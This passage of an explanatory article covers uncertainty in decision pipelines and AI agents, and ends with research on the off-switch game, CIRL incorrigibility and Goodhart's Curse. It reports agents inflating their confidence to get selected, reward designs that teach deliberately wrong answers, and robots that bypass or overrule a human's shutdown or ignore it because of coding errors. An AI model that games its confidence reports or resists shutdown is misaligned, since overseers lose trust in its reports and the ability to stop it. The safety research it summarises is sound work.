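Gans's theorem assumes that whoever receives the probabilities applies the right cutoff without effort. He cites a 2023 study by Agarwal and colleagues in which radiologists received probabilities from an AI system and knew that the probabilities were well calibrated. Many still overrode the system's confident predictions with their less accurate judgements. The researchers recommended giving many cases either to a radiologist without AI support or to the AI alone.

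Under Gans's attention penalty, building preferences into training is better when the attention it saves is worth more than the information it loses. Suppose calibrated probabilities improve a doctor's decisions by 10 points and take 4 units of attention, while a model with built-in preferences improves them by 8 points and takes 1 unit. The model with built-in preferences is better if saving 3 units of attention is worth more than the 2 points lost.

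| Cost of one unit of attention | Net gain from calibrated probabilities | Net gain from built-in preferences |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 | 7.5 |
| 1 | 6 | 7 |
| 3 | −2, so the doctor ignores them | 5 |

The two methods break even at a cost of (10 − 8)/(4 − 1), or about 0.67 per unit. Above a cost of 2.5, the doctor does better by ignoring the calibrated probabilities and treating everyone according to the average risk, but still benefits from the simpler model.

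This reversal holds only if the interface is fixed. Gans acknowledges that a designer could instead turn calibrated probabilities into risk bands or a plain recommendation, which would require less attention without changing what the model learns.

### Training on the decision

Decision-focused learning offers a stronger argument for using the decision in training. A simple model may be unable to represent the truth, so it will be wrong in some cases. Training on the decision shifts its errors to cases where they do little harm. In the earlier two-route example, the line with the worse fit led to better choices.

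Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017), in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, measure a prediction by how much worse the resulting decision is than the best possible one. This loss is hard to train on directly. In route planning, for example, a small change in the predicted travel times usually leaves the chosen route the same, so the loss stays flat and gives the training algorithm no direction, then jumps when the route changes. Elmachtoub and Grigas therefore derive a smoother substitute that training can minimise.

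They tested it on simulated journeys across a five-by-five grid with 40 road segments. A model predicted the cost of each segment from five features, and software then chose the cheapest route. The models trained on decisions were linear, but the true costs followed polynomials of degree 1 to 8, so a linear model fit worse as the degree rose. At degrees 1 and 2, training on decisions did about as well as least squares, which was slightly ahead when the data were noisy. At higher degrees, training on decisions generally did best.

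With 1,000 training examples and a degree of 6 or 8, the linear model trained on decisions clearly beat a random forest, which combines many decision trees and can learn curved relationships. With 5,000 examples, the random forest roughly caught up, so more data and a more flexible model can make up for not training on the decision.

Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization*, mathematically compare fitting a probability distribution and then optimising with choosing the distribution's parameters to minimise the loss from the resulting decisions. They measure how wrong the model is by δ, the extra loss that fitting the distribution first would still cause with unlimited data. When δ is large, minimising decision loss directly makes large losses less likely. When the model is exactly or nearly right, fitting the distribution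 first has the advantage.

Liu explains that turning predictions into decisions filters out much of the information in the data. Two predictions that lead to the same route have the same decision loss, even if one is far more accurate. This filtering helps a model that cannot fit everything, but it slows learning in a model that could have learned the truth.

These results are compatible with the X-ray experiments. A large neural network can represent far more complex patterns than a linear model can, so fitting some cases well probably causes fewer errors on others. The methods also differ, since a 99-to-1 weight changes a smooth prediction loss and does not measure the decision itself. A team with a simple model and one stable decision has good reason to try training on that decision. If the consequences of its errors change often, or several users need the same predictions, probabilities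 are safer, because a model trained for one decision may not have learned enough to support another.

### One predictor for many costs

In 2021, Parikshit Gopalan and co-authors proposed omniprediction, a way to combine some of the advantages of both approaches. An omnipredictor gives one probability for each case, and each user converts it into a decision using their own loss. For every loss in a broad family, these decisions must do about as well as the best model for that loss in a chosen comparison class. If the class consists of simple linear rules for flagging patients, a hospital could change its cost ratio from 99 to 19 without retraining and still roughly match the best linear rule for each ratio. Gopalan and co-authors proved that multicalibration is enough for convex losses. It requires the probabilities to be calibrated and, roughly, that among patients with the same predicted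 probability, no rule in the class can pick out those who are more likely to be sick. Within such a group, making the same decision for everyone therefore does at least as well as using a rule from the class that treats some patients differently. However, the guarantee is only as strong as the comparison class, and the omnipredictor may need to be more complex than the rules it has to match.

### Sending uncertain cases to a person

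With a probability available, a pipeline can also leave some decisions to a person. Suppose a radiologist's review costs r and always gives the right answer. Review is better than clearing the patient when r < q × c_FN, and better than flagging when r < (1 − q) × c_FP. The pipeline should therefore send a case for review when

r/c_FN < q < 1 − r/c_FP.

With a false alarm costing 1, a miss costing 19 and a review costing 0.5, this band runs from 2.6% to 50%.

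| Probability of pneumonia | Expected cost of clearing | Expected cost of flagging | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | Clear |
| 2% | 0.38 | 0.98 | Clear |
| 4% | 0.76 | 0.96 | Review, at 0.50 |
| 30% | 5.70 | 0.70 | Review, at 0.50 |
| 80% | 15.20 | 0.20 | Flag |

Review lowers the expected cost for the five patients from 2.14 to 1.68. If the radiologist has time to review only one of them, it should be the patient at 4%. That review saves 0.26, compared with 0.20 for the patient at 30%, because a review saves the most when the probability is at the cutoff. A review that cost 0.95 or more would not be worthwhile for any patient.

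Gans describes the same arrangement for language models. A scoring model estimates the probability that an answer is acceptable, and the system uses that estimate to decide whether to show the answer, refuse, generate another or send the case to a person. An operator that adopts a stricter safety policy can change the range of probabilities that sends a case to a person without changing the scoring model.

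The right band also depends on how good the reviewer is. If the radiologist misses 10% of the pneumonias but never raises a false alarm, the expected loss from a review is 0.5 + 0.1 × 19q, and the band narrows to about 3–17%. The patient at 4% should still go to the radiologist, but the pipeline should now flag the patient at 30% directly.

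## How can uncertainty be carried through several steps?

A pipeline can apply its cutoff last only if the earlier steps pass their probabilities along. Often, each step instead passes along only a single result, which the next step treats as certain.

Suppose a program first decides how to read an ambiguous sentence, then works out who did what in it. Reading A has a probability of 0.40, reading B has 0.35, and other readings share the remaining 0.25. The best interpretation in the second step has a probability of 0.5 if A is right and 0.9 if B is right. A program that keeps only A ends with a combination that has a probability of 0.40 × 0.5 = 0.20. If it had kept both, it would have found a more probable one, at 0.35 × 0.9 = 0.315. It could safely drop the other readings, because no combination that uses them can exceed 0.25.

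Jenny Finkel, Christopher Manning and Andrew Ng worked on this problem in 2006, when language-processing systems chained together separate programs for tasks such as finding names and parsing grammar. Each program drew an output at random according to its probabilities, instead of passing on its best one, and the next program worked from that draw. After many runs, the researchers took the most frequent final answer, which combined the support from all the different readings that led to it. The method improved on the usual pipeline in two tasks, working out who did what to whom and judging whether one text implies another, but it required running the programs many times.

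### What a step can pass on

Samples are one of several formats for passing on uncertainty, and each suits different decisions.

| Format | What a later step can do with it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Samples | Run almost any calculation on each sample | Many runs, and rare outcomes may not appear |
| Short list with probabilities | Compare the options and revise their probabilities | Omits everything else, unless an "other" entry holds the remaining probability |
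| Quantiles | Set stock levels, reserves and safety margins | Quantiles from different sources do not simply add up |
| Mean and variance | Combine estimates and weight them by precision | Hides separate peaks and rare extremes |
| Prediction set | Check whether every plausible value leads to the same action | Does not show which values are likelier |
| Words | Decide what to ask or look up next | Takes time to read and does not fit into a calculation |

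A hundred samples have a 37% chance of missing an outcome whose probability is 1%, so they are unreliable for estimating the risk of rare disasters. Keeping only a mean and variance can lead to worse decisions even when the outcomes are ordinary. The shop in the earlier example faces demand of 50 or 150 with equal chance, so the mean is 100 and the standard deviation is 50. A manager who receives only those two numbers and assumes a normal distribution would put the 60% quantile at about 113. Ordering 113 units earns 363 on average, compared with 400 for ordering 150.

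Words can be more useful than numbers when the next step is to gather information. *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an office assistant that must decide whether a contractor can have an exception to a spending policy. It has found rules for employees but little about contractors. A confidence of 60% would show that the answer may be wrong, but a note about the missing contractor rules would also show what to search for.

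### Prediction sets with a guarantee

Conformal prediction produces a set of values that contains the right answer with a chosen probability, such as 90%, even if the model's own probabilities are badly calibrated. A developer collects examples with known answers that the model did not train on. For each one, she calculates an error score, such as 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right answer. With 99 examples and a target of 90%, she takes the 90th smallest score. If it is 0.7, the set for a new sentence includes every reading with an error score of at most 0.7, meaning a probability of at least 0.3. In the example above, the set would contain A and B.

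The guarantee depends on exchangeability, meaning the old examples and the new one were equally likely to arrive in any order. The new example's score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among all the scores, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. For n old examples and a permitted miss rate of α, the developer uses the score ranked (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

The 90% is an average over cases, so if four-fifths of sentences are easy, the sets might contain the right reading for 95% of the easy sentences and only 70% of the hard ones. Selection can also break the guarantee. If software generates thousands of answers and keeps the highest-scoring one, that answer is no longer exchangeable with the ordinary answers in the developer's examples. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, point out that exchangeability also fails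 across the steps of an AI agent, because each step depends on what happened before.

Even if the guarantee holds at every step, misses accumulate. If each of five sets has a 90% chance of containing the right answer, the chance that all five do could be as low as 50%. To guarantee 90% for the whole chain, the developer would need 98% at each step, which requires larger sets.

### Why separate tags are not enough

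An uncertainty tag is a machine-readable statement, attached to an output, of how uncertain that output is, such as "plus or minus 1". When a later step calculates something new from a tagged value, it also has to calculate the uncertainty of the result. For a small error in one input, the error in the result is about the input error multiplied by the slope of the calculation, which is how much the result changes per unit change in the input. For example, if a square room is 10 metres wide, its area is 100 square metres and grows by about 20 square metres per extra metre of width. If the width has a standard deviation of 0.1 metres, the area has a standard deviation of about 20 × 0.1 = 2 square metres.

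With two inputs, the result also depends on how their errors are related. If the errors have standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation ρ, the variance of their sum is

s₁² + s₂² + 2ρs₁s₂.

Suppose both standard deviations are 1. If the errors always match, the sum has a standard deviation of 2. If they are independent, it is 1.41, and if they are always opposite, it is 0. The two tags are the same in all three cases, so a later step that has only the tags cannot calculate the sum's standard deviation.

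Bornholt, Mytkowicz and McKinley (2014), in *Uncertain&lt; T &gt;*, studied the same problem in ordinary software. Their example program takes two GPS positions five seconds apart, divides the distance by five to get a speed, and congratulates the user if the speed is above 4 miles per hour. Suppose each position has an error of 4 metres along the direction of travel. If the errors are independent, the speed has an error of about 2.5 miles per hour, and the program congratulates someone walking at 3 miles per hour about a third of the time. If both positions are off by the same amount in the same direction, the errors cancel. In an earlier report, Bornholt and colleagues mention software that calculated walking speeds of 59 miles per hour.

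Researchers created a data type for programming languages in which a variable holds a distribution instead of a single number. The software tracks which variables each result came from, so two results that share an input stay linked. When the program reaches a yes-or-no question, it draws samples to test whether the answer is probable enough, for instance whether there is at least a 90% chance that the speed is above 4. This improved accuracy in their sensor and machine-learning examples, but programmers still had to supply a realistic distribution for each original input.

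Probabilities of success raise the same difficulty. Lin and colleagues give an example in which an agent has two steps, each with a 50% chance of success, and needs both to succeed. Multiplying the probabilities gives 25%. But if one coin toss decides both steps, the true chance is 50% when they succeed on the same side of the coin and zero when they succeed on opposite sides. In general, for success probabilities p₁ and p₂, it is

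p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two steps each have a 90% chance of success and their outcomes have a correlation of 0.5, the chance that both succeed is 85.5%, while multiplying the two chances gives 81%. Lin and colleagues found a positive correlation between steps in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, where multiplying the steps' actual success rates made agents look less reliable than they were. If multiplying an agent's stated confidences makes it look far too reliable, positive correlation cannot be the cause, and the confidences themselves need checking.

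### Do agents do better with the information?

Language-model agents carry out tasks in steps, such as searching the web or running a program. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, observe that the next step usually receives only the chosen action, so a search query that narrowly beat three alternatives looks the same as one the model was sure about. Across the models they tested, passing on an uncertainty signal reduced overconfidence in the later step.

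Early methods for agents mainly measured risk. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026) describes SAUP, which weights the uncertainty of each step according to its context, and UProp, which separates the uncertainty of the current step from the uncertainty inherited from earlier steps. A better risk estimate can flag a likely failure, but the agent completes more tasks only if it then acts differently.

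Zhang, Choubey and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, tested these two things separately. Their agent gives a confidence from 0 to 1 with each action and explains its doubts. One version only keeps the confidence and explanation in the agent's memory. In another, when confidence is low, the software prompts the agent to address its doubts, generate three new proposals and choose among them by confidence and agreement. A third version does both. They compared these versions with ReAct, a standard method in which the agent alternates between reasoning and acting, and with a method that samples several answers and looks for agreement. Besides ALFWorld, they used WebShop, a simulated online store. Calibration error here compares the confidence at the last step with actual success.

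| Method | ALFWorld success | WebShop success | ALFWorld calibration error | WebShop calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 63.6% | 29.3% | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| Sampling several answers | 69.5% | 37.1% | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| Tags in memory only | 65.7% | 31.4% | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| Reflection when confidence is low | 72.9% | 38.6% | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Tags and reflection | 74.3% | 42.9% | 0.17 | 0.19 |

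Tags in memory made the agent much better calibrated but barely more successful. If the test had 140 tasks, which would fit the percentages, the tags led to only three more successes on each benchmark, and that could easily be chance. The larger gains came from acting on low confidence. Extra computation explains part of those gains, since sampling several answers also helped, but the combined version beat sampling by about five points on each benchmark.

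Reflection also did some harm. On 14.3% of all ALFWorld tasks, the combined version succeeded where ReAct had failed, but on 3.6% it failed where ReAct had succeeded. (The paper describes these as shares of ReAct's failures and successes, but they match the overall gain only as shares of all tasks.) Zhang and colleagues found that confidence often rose more after reflection in runs that went on to fail than in runs that succeeded, so reflection can remove an agent's justified doubt.

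### Passing on more than a score

*LProp* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which shares most of its authors with the earlier *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, presents a method that passes on much more information and tests it with pairs of agents. The first agent reads private evidence and lists possible answers, each with a probability and a compressed copy of the model's activations. The second agent receives this list and new public evidence, but not the private evidence.

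A small trained network then estimates how the new evidence should change each probability. In its simplest form, the method multiplies each old probability by e^d, where d is the estimated change, and rescales the results to add up to 100%. If two answers start at 60% and 40%, and the network estimates a change of −1 for the first and 0 for the second, they become 36% and 64%. An agent that had received only the first answer could not have switched to the second.

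The researchers compared LProp with SAUP, UProp, TRACER, and the method of Zhang and colleagues. The next table shows how much the final answers overlapped with the correct ones, out of 100.

| Test | Qwen3-8B, best other method | Qwen3-8B, LProp | Mistral-7B, best other method | Mistral-7B, LProp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 78.7 | 83.1 | 71.9 | 80.1 |
| StrategyQA (yes-or-no reasoning) | 67.5 | 72.5 | 59.2 | 65.0 |
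| MMLU mathematics | 89.2 | 89.5 | 46.8 | 58.9 |
| HotpotQA | 51.3 | 52.5 | 29.0 | 40.2 |

LProp did best in all eight settings, though with the stronger Qwen model its lead on mathematics and HotpotQA was small. It was also best at detecting errors. On BoolQ with Qwen, it rated a random wrong answer as more uncertain than a random right one 80% of the time, against 70% for the best competitor. LProp used 61% fewer tokens on average than Zhang and colleagues' method because it did not write out reflections.

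This comparison favours LProp because it learned from labelled examples for each setting, while Zhang and colleagues' method needs no training. A more controlled experiment with Qwen gives better evidence that the extra information matters. When the researchers replaced the activations with probabilities alone, or with a text summary of up to 128 tokens, the second agent corrected fewer of the first agent's errors on all four tests.

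Shi and colleagues' method requires access to a model's activations, which commercial providers rarely give, and a network trained for one model may not work with another. Every program can read a simple tag such as "70% confident", so teams that combine models from different companies will probably have to rely on lists, probabilities and words.

### When later steps misread the tag

A later step can ignore a tag, as the weak results for tags in memory suggest, or apply it to the wrong thing. Xia and colleagues warn that a checker's score for one draft can later be treated as the reliability of the whole system. The number stays the same, so comparing it before and after the transfer would not reveal the error. They recommend that developers specify what each uncertainty signal refers to and which decisions it can support.

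A tag can also be accurate for one step but misleading about the result. *PropUQ-MAS* (2026) points out that an agent's output may look confident even though it relies on a faulty message from an earlier agent. If a summariser faithfully condenses a false report, "95% confident" may be accurate for the summary even though the facts in it are false. The problem is harder when several agents exchange messages, because one bad message can reach the final answer by many routes.

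Agents' stated confidence is often a poor guide even to their own work. Lin and colleagues studied four models on tasks of up to 50 steps and found that stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than the step number alone. Averaging over all steps also hid overconfidence that appeared late in the tasks. In the LProp experiments, Zhang and colleagues' method, which relies on stated confidence, did worse than chance at detecting Mistral's errors on three of the four tests, so a later step would have done better on those tests to trust the less confident answers.

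### When the tag becomes a target

When a pipeline uses tags to help choose an output, it favours high tags just as it favours high scores. Suppose ten models each have a 70% chance of being right, and their stated confidences are unbiased but have errors with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If the pipeline always picks the most confident model, the stated confidence of its picks will average about 85%, but they will still be right only 70% of the time.

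Models may also exaggerate their confidence. In *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), language-model agents systematically inflated their confidence when the system used it to choose among them. *The Confidence Game* (2026) models an agent that reports its confidence to a user, who then decides whether to delegate a task to it. Even though the user learns from experience whether to trust the agent, honest reporting is not an equilibrium, because the agent can gain by misreporting. In the paper's experiments, the language model inflated its confidence in nearly every situation.

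Scoring confidence against outcomes reduces the incentive to exaggerate but may not remove it. Suppose a model's training reward subtracts a Brier score for its stated confidence and adds 0.05 whenever a pipeline selects its answer, and the pipeline selects only answers with a stated confidence of at least 80%. If an answer has a 70% chance of being correct, claiming 80% increases the average Brier penalty by 0.1² = 0.01. This is less than the 0.05 bonus, so exaggerating raises the model's expected reward. The same is true for any chance between about 58% and 80%. If the developer multiplies the Brier penalty by ten, the range shrinks to between about 73% and 80%.

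A heavier penalty can create another problem. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, analyse rewards that give 1 for a correct answer and subtract k times the Brier score. With an honest confidence of p, the average reward is

p − kp(1 − p).

At k = 1, an honest answer earns p² on average, as in Damani and colleagues' method. At k = 2, an honest answer with a 30% chance of being right earns −0.12 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of zero earns 0. The deliberately wrong answer earns more whenever the true chance of being right is below 50%. Tan and colleagues found that models learned to give such answers on some questions in practical datasets. To prevent this, a developer who multiplies the penalty by ten must also raise the reward for correctness to at least ten.

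Scoring also requires outcomes, and a pipeline may never learn whether the answers it rejected were right. The scheme in *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* therefore relies on audits that do not depend on the reported confidence, and it offsets what an agent gains from being selected. With help calculating their payoffs, agents exaggerated their confidence much less under this scheme, but also under another scoring scheme. The guarantees assume that agents do not collude, plan ahead or change their answers in response to the scheme. If another model decides which answers are correct, agents learn to predict that model's verdicts, including its mistakes.

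### A record for one output

*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) uses a simple record for each step of an agent's work, containing what the agent observed, its reasoning, its action, its confidence and an explanation. Xia and colleagues suggest recording more of the context, including what the uncertainty is about, whose it is and how someone will use it. For the shop's demand forecast, a record along these lines might look like this:

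| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Value | 100 units (mean) |
| What it measures | Customer demand at shop 1 on 7 December, including sales lost if stock runs out |
| Distribution | 50 units: 50%; 150 units: 50% |
| Source | Demand model, version 3 |
| Date | 4 December, 18:00 |
| Shared inputs | Regional weather forecast of 4 December |
| Track record | Of the last 200 days with a 50% forecast of high demand, 96 had high demand |
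| Valid if | The price stays at 10 and the shop opens for the full day |
| Expires | End of 7 December |

The value is for programs that can handle only one number, and it is labelled as a mean so that people don't use it as an order quantity. A later step can use the track record to check whether the 50% is well calibrated. The conditions of validity can be machine-readable, so that a change of price automatically triggers a new forecast. If the record for shop 2 lists the same weather forecast, the warehouse manager can see that demand at the two shops may rise and fall together, and ask for joint samples before deciding how much to order for both.

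## Does uncertainty about the goal make an optimiser safe?

A record of uncertainty helps only if the step that receives it acts on it. In theory, an AI agent that is unsure what people want has a reason to do so. If it aims to serve a person, her objection to a plan is evidence that the plan is bad, so the agent does better by letting her stop it. An agent that has reduced its beliefs about her wishes to one number learns nothing from the objection. This is the strongest theoretical argument for keeping the distribution, but critics doubt that it holds for real systems.

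### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues set out the argument as a game between a robot and a human. The robot can take an action that is worth U to the human. The human knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution for it. The robot's objective is to maximise the value the human gets, and it moves first.

| Robot's move | Result if the human allows the action | Result if the human presses the switch |
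|---|---|---|
| Act at once, bypassing the switch | U | U |
| Propose the action and wait | U | 0 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

A rational human allows the action if U is zero or more and presses the switch otherwise, so waiting always yields the larger of U and 0. A robot that doesn't wait has to make the same choice whatever U turns out to be, so it can average at most the larger of U's mean and 0. With a rational human, waiting is therefore never worse than the other moves, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative (Theorem 1 of the paper).

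Suppose the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation σ. Acting at once earns 1 on average. Waiting avoids the loss whenever U is negative, which adds an average of

σφ(1/σ) − Φ(−1/σ),

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve and Φ is the probability of falling below a given point.

| Standard deviation of the belief | Chance that the action does harm | Gain from waiting for a rational human | Human error rate that cancels the gain |
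|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31% | 0.40 | 22% |
| 1 | 16% | 0.08 | 7% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 0.004 | 0.4% |
| 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |

The last column assumes that the human is equally likely to make the wrong choice whatever the value of U. Acting at once is then better when the error rate exceeds L/(G + L), where G is the average of U with losses counted as zero and L is the average loss with gains counted as zero. With a standard deviation of 2, this threshold is 0.40/(1.40 + 0.40) = 22%.

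The bottom row illustrates the paper's Corollary 1. A robot that is certain of U gains nothing by waiting, so it defers only if it thinks the human makes no mistakes. If software gives the robot only the mean of U, the robot belongs in this row, however wide the original distribution was. Certainty equivalence implies that the mean would be enough if the robot could learn nothing more about its goal, but it can learn from the human's choice.

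The robot can learn from the human's choice only if that choice depends on U. If lightning struck the switch at random, the expected value of waiting would be a weighted average of U's expected value and 0, which can't exceed the larger of the two.

### When the human makes mistakes

Deferring to someone who often chooses badly can do harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where a big red off switch would be irresponsible. They also model an adult who errs mostly when little is at stake. In one version, she wrongly stops an action worth 0.5 about 38% of the time, but an action worth 5 less than 1% of the time. Such errors discourage deferring to her less than equally frequent errors on important decisions would. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any belief and any pattern of human error, and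 finds that the robot's best move depends on only five statistics, so the robot may need more than a mean but not the full distribution.

In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) model a robot that learns a human's tastes from a series of choices, such as which of two amounts of butter makes a better risotto. They prove that if the human sometimes errs, the robot has a reason to defer only if it is uncertain about those tastes. Uncertainty alone is not enough, because the robot may still expect to do better by acting.

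They also ran 1,000 simulations, each with 30 noisy comparisons. A robot that kept only its best estimate of the human's tastes never deferred, which their proof already guaranteed. More usefully, three ways of approximating the full distribution led to fairly similar decisions, although some took much less computation than others, so a rough distribution may be enough. But if asking has some downside for the human, a robot that is certain of her tastes never defers, even when she is perfectly rational.

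Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that making the robot less certain strengthens its incentive to wait, but lowers the value it produces once its uncertainty exceeds what the evidence justifies. A robot that discounts what it has learned about a customer makes worse choices, and the loss is greater when it has more actions to choose from.

In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) shows that even a small rate of human error can remove an AI's incentive to ask before acting. Rob, an AI assistant, is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. He believes its value to her is equally likely to be anywhere from −10 to 90, so booking without asking is worth 40 on average. If Alice always answers correctly, she approves the booking 90% of the time, and it is then worth 45 on average, so asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. If a fraction e of her answers are wrong, asking is worth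 40.5 − 41e, so Rob should book without asking once e exceeds about 1.2%.

At an error rate of 2%, there is still a 16% chance that Alice would like the hotel after she says "no". Booking would gain 45 on average if she would like it and lose 5 if she wouldn't, so its expected value is 2.8. Rob would therefore book regardless of what she said. An agent can value information without deferring, because deferring also means giving up the option to overrule the answer. For any error rate above zero, a sufficiently confident robot would overrule a "no".

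Overruling Alice is reasonable if Rob's confidence is justified, as the car's would be with the toddler. But designers turned to uncertainty because they could not write down people's goals correctly, and Neth argues that writing down the right prior beliefs about those goals is probably just as hard. He adds that cautious designers might want agents that give extra weight to the worst case, but such agents sometimes have reason to refuse free information because it could mislead them. The robot in the game maximises expected utility, but Neth notes that nothing in the architecture of current language models obviously makes them do the same.

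### When the robot's model is wrong

The off-switch game is part of a wider framework called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), in which a robot learns a person's goal from her behaviour. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines what happens when the designers make a mistake. In its example, a robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth either 2 or −50 with equal chance, and only the human knows which. One robot in ten has a sign error in its code and believes the risky action is worth 2 or 54.

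The faulty robot is still uncertain, but it assigns probability 1 to the risky action being good, so an order to stop gives it no reason to stop. In 5% of games, the risky action is worth −50 and is certain to go ahead, which lowers the average result by 2.5. The other 95% of games can earn at most 2 each, so the average is negative whatever the human does.

Designers can instead make the robot always obey the switch. The human orders the safe action, then orders a shutdown if the robot ignores her. Working robots score 1 and faulty ones score 0, for an average of 0.9. But this fails if a faulty robot can take another route where nobody can press the switch.

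Carey also considers rewarding the robot for shutting down. A large reward makes even robots that work properly shut down, so they produce nothing. A reward equal to what the robot expects to earn by continuing makes it nearly indifferent, so its choice depends on whether avoiding the switch would slightly lower or raise its expected reward. Carey therefore favours systems whose shutdown depends on one small component that engineers can verify, rather than on a complete and correct model of human goals.

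### When the robot has private information

Even a correct robot with a perfectly rational human can have reason not to wait. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give an example in which an AI assistant has code for deleting a user's files. The user knows which version of the operating system she has, and the assistant knows which version the code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it has these payoffs:

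| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| User has the old version | 3 | −5 |
| User has the new version | −1 | 5 |

Suppose the assistant always asks but cannot say which code it has. The user should refuse if she has the old version, since running the code would average −1, and agree if she has the new one, since it would average 2. This policy earns 1 on average. The assistant earns more, (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75, if it runs old code without asking and asks only about new code. Old code does little harm on the wrong system, so the assistant doesn't need the user's judgement before running it.

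If the assistant could tell the user which code it had, she could approve only compatible code, and always asking would earn (3 + 5)/4 = 2. More generally, Garber and colleagues prove that always deferring is optimal if the human knows everything relevant that the assistant knows, and that the assistant never needs to defer if it knows everything relevant that the human knows. When each knows something relevant that the other doesn't, giving the human more information or allowing limited communication can make the assistant defer less often. Extra information never lowers the best achievable payoff, but a designer can't assume that it will strengthen the incentive to ask.

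These results assume that asking the user has no downside, that she and the assistant interact only once, and that both want the same outcome. Under the last assumption, an assistant that bypasses the user is helping her, but an outside observer might not be able to tell it from one with a faulty goal.

### Goodhart's Curse

The off-switch game has a single proposed action, but a capable agent may search through a vast number of actions. This search favours actions whose value the agent overestimates. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, coined "Goodhart's Curse" for this combination of the optimizer's curse and Goodhart's law. *Goodhart's Curse*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, argues that the problem can remain when an agent has a distribution over goals instead of one estimate.

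The argument distinguishes people's real values from the formal definition of those values that designers give an agent. The agent may start out unsure what the definition implies. Learning reduces that uncertainty but doesn't correct the definition. Suppose designers define human values in terms of what human brains want. At first the agent knows little about brains, so it treats a shout of "stop" as evidence about its goal. Once it has scanned a brain in detail and worked out that its definition favours giving everyone heroin, it learns nothing new about its goal from the shouting.

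In the off-switch game, this protection can fade quickly. As the standard deviation of the robot's belief falls from 2 to 0.5, the gain from waiting falls from 0.40 to 0.004. This is harmless if the robot is learning what people value, but dangerous if it is becoming certain about a flawed definition.

Designers could try to keep the agent permanently uncertain about its goal. Arbital objects that if no evidence can settle what the goal is, a shout of "stop" can't change the agent's mind either. An agent cautious enough to avoid every possible mistake might also never act, and its programmers would be tempted to remove the caution in cases they judged safe. An optimiser would then exploit any errors in that judgement.

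According to Arbital, nobody has worked out exactly when the curse applies. If the proxy and the goal are positively correlated and jointly normal, choosing the highest proxy score is still the best way to get a high goal value. The argument therefore shows only that uncertainty about the goal can fail to make an optimiser safe.

### Can an agent include all of its uncertainty?

Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, is more optimistic. In *Defeating Goodhart and the "closest unblocked strategy" problem* (2019), he notes that an agent banned from one harmful action may choose the nearest harmful action that the ban doesn't cover. A robot that learns only to avoid babies may run over vases instead. Armstrong proposes that the robot treat the baby as one example of the things people value, and estimate how many others its designers forgot to mention. If the agent properly accounts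 for all such uncertainty, he argues, "there no longer remains a Goodhart problem at all".

Suppose a shortcut would save the robot 4 points but crush three unfamiliar objects. The robot loses 10 points for each object it crushes that people value, and none for any other object.

| Share of objects the robot thinks people value | Expected cost of the shortcut | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Shortcut |
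| 1 in 12 | 2.5 | Shortcut |
| 1 in 6 | 5 | Long way round |
| 1 in 3 | 10 | Long way round |

Uncertainty prevents the damage here only if the robot is uncertain enough. If people value one object in three but the robot believes they value one in twelve, it takes a shortcut that loses 10 on average to save 4. Armstrong suggests that if the designers repeatedly raise their estimate, the robot could notice this and raise its own further.

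The robot's choice of route in this example depends only on the mean cost per object. The improvement therefore comes from a better mean, whereas the benefit in the off-switch game came from the robot's ability to learn from the human before acting.

### Is a mixture of wrong goals any safer?

Abram Demski replied to Armstrong in *Does Bayes beat Goodhart?* He asks why it would be safe to optimise a weighted average of several slightly wrong goals if optimising one is dangerous, since the average is also a slightly wrong goal. The average may be closer to the truth than any of its parts and so withstand more optimisation, but Demski expects it to fail eventually too.

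Even if one of the goals is exactly right, the agent may sacrifice it. Put every goal on a scale from 0 for the worst possible outcome to 1 for the best, and let the true goal have weight w. The outcome that is best for the true goal scores at least w in the weighted average. An outcome that gives the true goal only t scores at most wt + (1 − w). The agent will therefore never choose an outcome unless

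wt + (1 − w) ≥ w, which means t ≥ (2w − 1)/w.

| Weight on the true goal | Lowest value the true goal can end up with |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.33 |
| 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 0.89 |

If an agent gives the true goal a weight of 0.4 and the other goals a combined weight of 0.6, an outcome worth 0 under the true goal and 1 under all the others scores 0.6. The agent prefers it to an outcome worth 1 under the true goal and 0 under the others, which scores 0.4. The weight therefore sets the rate at which the agent trades the true goal against the others, and does not guarantee the true goal 40% of the available value.

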